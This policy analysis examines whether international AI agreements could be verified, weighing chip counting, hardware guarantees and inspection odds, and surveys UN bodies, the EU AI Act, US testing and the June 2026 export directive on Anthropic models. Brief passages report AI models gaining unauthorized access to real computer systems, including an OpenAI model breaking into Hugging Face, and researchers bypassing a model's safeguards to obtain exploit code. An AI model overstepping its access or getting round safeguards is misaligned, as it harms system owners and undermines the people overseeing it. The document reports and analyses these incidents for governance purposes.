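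Rivals can't easily tell which of these they are facing, and the country building the data center may not know either. One practical advantage of resilience over MAIM is that a government can improve it without knowing how far its rivals have got. But resilience would not slow a race, and it could speed one up by making racing safer.

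## Could an international agreement on AI be verified?

Governments might prefer an agreement to threats of sabotage, but few would limit their own AI while a rival could cheat without anyone noticing. Inspectors can verify nuclear agreements largely because they can weigh plutonium and uranium. AI has no such material, so most proposals rely on counting the chips used to train the largest models. Counting chips could verify a limit on very large training runs, at least for some years, but it would reveal almost nothing about the software inside a weapon.

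### What nuclear inspectors count

IAEA inspectors check a nuclear plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

**missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock**

The answer is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes, so the IAEA sets a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it calls a "significant quantity". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives a definition that allows for material lost in manufacturing a bomb. The agency also sets a detection time, which should roughly match the time a country would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

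Even with wider access, inspectors often can't rule out undeclared material. In 2024, 137 countries had both full safeguards and the Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but in 61 it could vouch only for the declared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also have to check declared data centers and find undeclared ones. The agreement would have to cover the strongest powers, whereas the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons.

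Arms treaties between the superpowers relied on physical measurements too. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with AI, where researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but not yet well enough to produce evidence of the harm it might do that experts everywhere would accept.

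### How many chips would a banned model need?

An agreement could cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model at, say, 10^26. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful ones in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.

**chips needed = 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000**

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, so this run would draw about 32 megawatts. A site that size is hard to overlook. But if a better training method gave the same result with a tenth of the operations, 3,200 chips would be enough, drawing only about 3 megawatts.

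A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the original run would take about 290 days instead of 90. A ceiling therefore can't just limit the size of a data center, and inspectors would have to track how long the chips had been running.

Proposals differ on how much computation a training run should be allowed to use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which 320 H100 chips could perform in 90 days. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would allow up to 10^27 operations, which would take 320,000 H100s the same time. A lower limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it is much harder to verify.

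### From the chip factory to the inspection

The first step is to register AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialized memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a data center.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips and that researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think most of the rest are traceable too, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. That is enough for about 30 of the runs in the example, which is equivalent to a nuclear inspector being unable to account for 30 significant quantities of plutonium.

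Software could help check where a registered chip is. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometers from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, so someone who managed to extract the key could defeat it.

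The second step is to find the data centers, including any that a country hides. The table shows how the clues disappear as sites get smaller.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of spotting it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor |
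| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | Almost none |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes mostly from one test, in which software searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Nobody had tried to hide those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government did try, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection. So the 32,000-chip site is visible by default, but a state might still be able to hide it.

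The third step is to confirm what the chips have been doing, because a data center that trains a banned model looks the same from outside as one that forecasts the weather. Software can recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with about 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but only when the operator isn't trying to fool it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to catch operators who violate rules on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots, for instance by repeating short stretches of it.

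The last step is a site visit, in which inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register, take snapshots from a random sample of chips and check that supposedly idle chips were off. If they sampled one chip in 1,000 and a cheater had used 3,200 for a banned run, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of those chips (1 − 0.999^3,200). If the cheater had used only 320, the chance would be 27%. Like satellites, random sampling works much better against large violations. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, but it takes a lot of staff and doesn't provide continuous monitoring.

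### Six layers

Shavit's paper is now mainly of historical interest, since later proposals have built on it. The fullest of these is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who describe six kinds of check:

- security features inside the chips, which log what they do
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
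- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

They call these layers "largely independent" and think each could eventually verify compliance alone. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one of the six would catch it 98% of the time. But a cheater would look for the weakest point. If only the three layers that rely on people could detect a hidden data center, the chance of catching it would fall to 88%, and would be lower still if the same secrecy could defeat all three.

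Governments could start the three people-based layers fairly soon. It is unclear how well these layers would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical layers until research has progressed substantially.

### A guard on every chip

The most ambitious design is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor sits next to the AI chip inside a sealed case and monitors everything that goes in or out. It could prove to a foreign government that a training run had stayed below the ceiling without revealing the model. It could also block a banned run, and destroy its secret keys if someone opened the case.

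Each country would worry that another had built a secret weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, that must always give the same answer. They also suggest that inspectors test a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices were sabotaged, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But a single sabotaged device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and the tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it.

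Cryptography is another weak point. Some designs for controls inside chips check permissions with elliptic-curve signatures and build part of the system permanently into the hardware. Those signatures may be affected by the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. If a signature method fails, an agency can update the software, but it might have to replace millions of chips to change the parts built into the hardware.

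| Proposal | How ready it is | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots and training records | Needs research, especially a secure way to check the records | Unregistered chips and consumer devices |
| Six layers of Baker and colleagues | People-based layers could start soon; technical ones need research | Projects that use fewer than thousands of chips for months |
| FlexHEG devices of Aarne and Petrie | Needs research, with several years for strong physical security | Chips without the device, and small unregistered stocks |

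Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. He cites one estimate that controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. If work had started in earnest in December 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering company Amodo describes a trial system it is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its methods and publish the results, including the failures. These are useful tests, but a rack is a tiny fraction of a 32,000-chip site, and both companies stand to benefit from the field's success.

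In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In November, Shih, Song and colleagues called for joint research on verification methods that both the US and China could trust (2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

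### A shrinking target

Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to build a model of a given ability, but it is hard to say how fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate doesn't measure the cost of training. Use gets cheaper partly because companies train small models to imitate large ones, and someone still has to train the large one first. Even for use, *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

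The table shows how quickly the 32,000-chip run would shrink at three possible rates.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after one year | After two years | Time until a 10,000-chip site is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16,000 | 8,000 | 20 months |
| 3 times | 11,000 | 3,600 | 13 months |
| 13 times | 2,500 | 190 | 5 months |

The last row assumes that the cost of training a model falls as fast as the cost of using one, which the Epoch AI figure doesn't show. Even if the cost of training only halved each year, the training run would drop below the size that satellites reliably detect long before the new hardware was ready. Governments could lower the ceiling every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

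A developer can also get around a ceiling by spreading a training run over many places. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the best centralized training. Another way is to adapt an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a 10^26 run, that would mean 320 chips for 90 days. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card, which a chip register would not cover, trailed the frontier by a year or less.

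A verified ceiling could therefore delay the most capable new models, but it couldn't keep today's abilities from anyone for long. The delay would still matter if the greatest danger comes from the first system of its kind, because people would have time to study that system before small groups could build their own.

### Promises about weapons

On November 20, 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This sounds much broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new agreement would work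 (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

It would be far harder to verify than a ceiling on training.

| | Ceiling on training runs | Human control of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed to break the promise | Thousands of chips for months | Sometimes one chip inside the weapon |
| Traces outside | Power use, cooling equipment, chip purchases | Usually none |
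| Time needed to break it | Months | Minutes, with a new setting or software update |
| What an inspection could give away | Models and training methods | How to jam, fool or destroy the weapon |

Suppose American inspectors examined a Chinese drone on Monday and found that it couldn't fire without an operator's approval. The Chinese army could install different software on Tuesday, and the drone would look the same. The inspectors would have no equivalent of the neutron detector. Baker and colleagues mention limits on models built for military purposes as one possible rule. But they acknowledge that small systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks, and their scheme doesn't necessarily cover them.

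Limits on AI in nuclear command systems are even harder to verify. To confirm that no AI model influences a launch decision, an inspector would have to see the warning data, the software and the links between them, which are among any nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. A sealed device that recorded each human approval might help in theory, but no government is likely to let a rival help design hardware for its nuclear command system.

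Countries could still agree to limits that others can observe, such as how many autonomous ships may operate in an area or how close they may come to a submarine base. Satellites and patrols can check those limits without access to the ships' software. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested official US–China talks on military AI to build on the 2024 agreement. Such talks can establish what each side thinks it has promised, though they can't verify that it keeps those promises.

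Some promises need less checking than others. No leader wants software to start a nuclear war against his wishes, so each government has its own reason to keep people in charge of a launch, whatever its rival does. The exception is a government that automates retaliation to make its threats more believable. With drones, an army gains by cheating if waiting for human approval means losing them to jamming or to faster enemies. A promise to keep people in control of conventional weapons is therefore the most likely to fail without verification, and it is also nearly impossible to verify.

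### Secrecy and the price of agreement

Verification has to reveal whether a country is cheating without revealing much else. This is difficult for AI because an inspector could copy a model's files, and a tap on the cables between chips would be very useful for spying if someone tampered with it. Shavit proposes running the checks on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, so that inspectors could learn whether the training record was genuine without taking the model away. But the cluster would itself become an obvious target for spies.

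Both sides also need to gain something. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how China used American chips, it could sell China more of them instead of restricting exports to the whole country. But in November 2026, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centers abroad. China is also building its own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is many years behind, but a register that covered only TSMC's production would miss the chips it makes, so China would have to let inspectors into its factories as well.

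Without access of that kind, governments would have to rely mainly on intelligence, as they did for much of the Cold War. Suppose agencies have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret AI project. If the project takes two years because the country must first build a large data center, they have a 92% chance of finding it in time. If the country puts 3,200 chips into an existing warehouse and trains for three months, the chance is only 27%. Intelligence also produces suspicions that the accused country can deny. The IAEA can request a special inspection when its information is insufficient, and an AI agreement would need something similar, since governments might otherwise resort to sabotage based on a guess.

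Checks don't have to catch every violation if the ones they miss are too small to matter. A few extra warheads would have made little difference under New START, because neither side could have used them to escape retaliation. With AI, the importance of a small violation depends on how low the agreement sets its limit. A secret site with 10,000 chips gives a country little advantage over companies that openly use hundreds of thousands, but if everyone else keeps to a limit of 320, the same site could produce the most powerful model in the world.

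## What do existing AI laws, bodies and company rules cover?

No government has agreed to a limit on AI that its rivals can check, so containing the risk depends on a patchwork of United Nations bodies, national laws, testing institutes and company rules. The table shows whether each one covers military use, is binding, can obtain information and can stop something dangerous, and how fast it acts.

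| Body or rule | Military use | Binding | Can obtain information | Can stop something | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | No | Only what others publish or volunteer | No | About two months to report on an incident |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | No | No | No | One meeting a year |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Yes | No rules yet | No | No | Twelve years so far |
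| Military-AI summits and declarations | Yes | No | No | No | A summit every year or two |
| US–China leaders' meetings | Yes | No | Only what each side offers | Only if both leaders agree | Hours in theory |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Days for incident reports, probably months for a recall |
| National AI security institutes | Not the armed forces' own systems | No | With the company's consent | No | Weeks |
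| US export controls | Only by foreigners | Yes | Through license applications | Yes | Hours |
| Company safety frameworks | Sometimes, through terms of use | Mostly only by the company's choice | Yes, about its own models | Yes | Seconds to days |

Nothing in the table both covers the major powers' own armed forces and binds them.

### Civilian bodies at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarize AI research for governments. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so neither covers nuclear command or autonomous weapons.

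The panel published its brief on AI agents in September 2026, about two months after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. That is quick for a UN body, but far too slow to help during an incident. The panel also can't demand a company's records.

The two leading AI powers also disagree about whether the UN should do this work. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. China favors a larger UN role and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*.

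### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that governments can extend with protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army was known to have used them in battle, so the treaty seemed a natural place to deal with autonomous weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to agree on binding rules on these weapons by 2026.

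Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. The treaty's 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The members instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which could be a binding protocol or a set of guidelines. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition.

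Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called the result "an empty agreement." The absence of the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the consensus rule, because even if Russia had accepted the word, it could still have blocked the finished treaty.

Willing countries wrote the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so that no single country could block them. China, Russia and the United States never joined either treaty, and five NATO members that border Russia have recently left the mine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make them less acceptable and harder to buy, but it would do little about a clash between the fleets of the largest nuclear powers.

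For now, the ordinary laws of war apply to these weapons. For example, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon they use. But these laws mainly protect people who aren't fighting. A drone that destroyed an early-warning radar during a war might break none of them, even if the attack convinced the other side that a nuclear strike was coming.

### Summits, declarations and US–China contacts

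The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a blueprint that included human control over nuclear weapons. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not endorse it.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and 58 countries had endorsed it by late 2024. It calls on armed forces to test AI systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. These measures could help prevent a flash war, but nobody checks whether countries follow them, and China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration.

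The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have held direct talks on AI. Their first official meeting, in May 2024, produced no agreement, but that November their presidents promised to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. The Shenzhen summit two years later added only a vague understanding about other military decisions. In an emergency, the two leaders could act much faster than any UN body if they were willing to talk.

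### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. Its strictest rules for large models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of the example treaty limit used earlier, so about 3,200 H100 chips could reach it in 90 days. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

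The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

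The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies must still follow the rules for the civilian version, so the Act may indirectly make some military AI safer. But the Commission has no authority over the targeting software an army builds with that model. It is less clear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, where AI companies first use their newest models.

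Separate duties cover "high-risk" uses, including AI that helps run power, water and gas supplies. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies and regulators time to prepare, but until it ends the duties won't apply to infrastructure, where experts and superforecasters most often expected the first major AI disaster to begin.

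China has binding rules too. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for many services offered to the public and allow regulators to order a company to fix or suspend a service. The measures do not apply to research that is not released for public use.

### Testing institutes and the American framework

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for dangerous abilities, but they need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. *Advancing a Global Framework* notes that the United States helped start an international network of such institutes that tests models jointly. AISI's work on cyber ranges shows that an institute can learn a lot without legal powers, but if AISI found a dangerous model, it could only warn people.

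In May 2026 the American government announced that a task force from several agencies would test leading models before release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off policy. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a process for such testing. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section creating it authorizes mandatory licensing.

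The tests measure only cyber abilities, so the process could miss a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as a tendency to escape its restrictions. Companies can also decline to take part. By late June, OpenAI, Google and others had submitted models, but Meta had not yet signed an agreement (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*).

The administration finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. The rules place no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is a large gap because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber skill. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the rules covered and whether they stopped companies from sharing models with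 other governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If the rules do prevent sharing, AISI could lose early access to the American models it most needs to test.

### The directive of June 12

Ten days after Trump signed the order for a voluntary process, his administration used a compulsory one. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, access to both versions of a model it had released on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners who used it to defend computer systems.

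Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply with a US export control directive, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
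|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| June 23 | A legal technology company sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets a list of American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Access to Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also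 describes the reported abilities as nothing new.

**The legal basis.** Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce relied on a regulation about military intelligence and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd, because the regulation covers users from specific countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered nearly all foreigners.

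Using an AI model may not involve an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user sees only the model's replies, never its weights or source code. The government could answer that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of those replies, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough, because the rules don't treat sharing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the code. Lawfare, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal framework at least "facially plausible." Commerce lifted the restrictions a week after the lawsuit, so courts may not settle the question soon.

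The government's directive stopped two of the world's most capable models within hours, which no other public body has shown it can do. But it also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair flaws. The American organizations on the June 26 list lost access for two weeks. Anyone who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers had done could have used another model, so the directive probably did little to reduce the danger that prompted it, and it may have slowed some defenders.

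**The settlement.** Anthropic trained a new filter, which CAISI tested. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce may reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though Sam Altman said he didn't think the process was optimal.

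After these events, it is hard to call the American system purely voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only." A company that declines a request now knows that Commerce can shut down its product on a Friday evening. That gives the government real influence, but outsiders can't see what it asks for or predict when it will act.

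### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written framework for dangerous AI abilities, and the frameworks work in roughly the same way. Each company defines thresholds, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models against them. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, and sometimes before internal use.

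Companies know far more about their models than any regulator does and can stop them much faster, as OpenAI's 35-second halt system shows. But the managers who decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold lose money from a delay, and they can change the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to confirm first that the danger had changed. Even with that condition, one reckless company could lower the standard for others.

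Some governments have made parts of these frameworks binding. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size, and the law doesn't let the state halt a model.

Safety frameworks barely cover armed forces, but a company can restrict military customers through its terms of use. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the government tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Lawfare calls legally dubious. A supplier can therefore set a limit where no treaty does, but an army can usually find another supplier or use an open model.

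### Who covers which risk

| Risk route | Who has a mandate | What they can do | Where nobody has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Each nuclear state, over its own forces | Order reviews and keep AI out of chosen steps | No international body can inspect these systems or set binding rules for them |
| Cyber | European Commission; US Commerce Department; NSA, CAISI and AISI as testers | Restrict or test closed models, and warn defenders | Open models already on people's computers; governments' own hacking tools |
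| Autonomous weapons | CCW members, for talks; each state, over its own weapons | Discuss rules, and review new weapons under the laws of war | No binding international limit on autonomy, and no one who can halt a clash between two countries |
| AI agents | The developer; European Commission; California, for reports and fines | Pause a model, demand information, or recall it in the EU | No international body can stop a dangerous training run; agents built on downloaded models |

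Oversight is strongest for commercial products and weakest for governments' own weapons. For cyber risks and AI agents, at least one regulator has the power to stop a closed model, but it cannot act outside its jurisdiction or stop a model once someone has published the weights. For nuclear command and autonomous weapons, each government supervises itself, and the dangers come largely from how two governments' systems react to each other.

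A single incident could also fall outside several institutions' mandates. Suppose an AI agent built on an open Chinese model broke into an American satellite network that carried both civilian and nuclear warning data. The Chinese developer could not recall the model, the European Commission would have no authority over the network, and the UN panel could not discuss the network's military role. The US government would have to respond alone, probably without knowing whether anyone had ordered the attack.

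### Adaptation or improvisation?

Optimists can point out that institutions adapted quickly in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, months before any government told it to. OpenAI paused its most capable research models twice. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and planned an independent review. Both companies told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public. Within a few months, the American government went from a hands-off policy to testing unreleased models, whereas the nuclear inspectorate took 12 years to set up. If companies and governments keep responding this fast, they may not need a grand treaty to avoid the worst accidents.

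Some of these acts of restraint were expensive, but nearly all were voluntary or improvised, and none required a company or country to give up its lead for good. OpenAI's pauses were short, and Anthropic's decision to withhold a model also brought it much publicity. Nobody yet knows what either company would do if holding back meant losing the race to a rival that didn't.

If one release is enough to spread a dangerous ability, voluntary restraint also has to work for every developer. If five companies could each build a model with that ability, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding it back, all five would do so only 59% of the time (0.9^5). With ten companies, the figure is 35%. Their decisions are not really independent, because one company's caution may encourage the others to wait, while one company's release may persuade them that waiting is pointless.

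Rivals abroad are the hardest part of this problem. The American framework works because companies want the government's goodwill, and a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." Chinese companies answer to their own government, but neither country can make the other's companies stop. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the Trump administration's stumbles on AI policy over the past two years illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop). He noted that the office that had restricted Anthropic's models was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China.

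Anthropic, the company affected by the directive, accepts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law could require evidence before a shutdown, exempt defenders who need the model, and give the company a quick appeal. It would make American decisions more predictable, but would have no authority over a Chinese laboratory or anyone's nuclear command.
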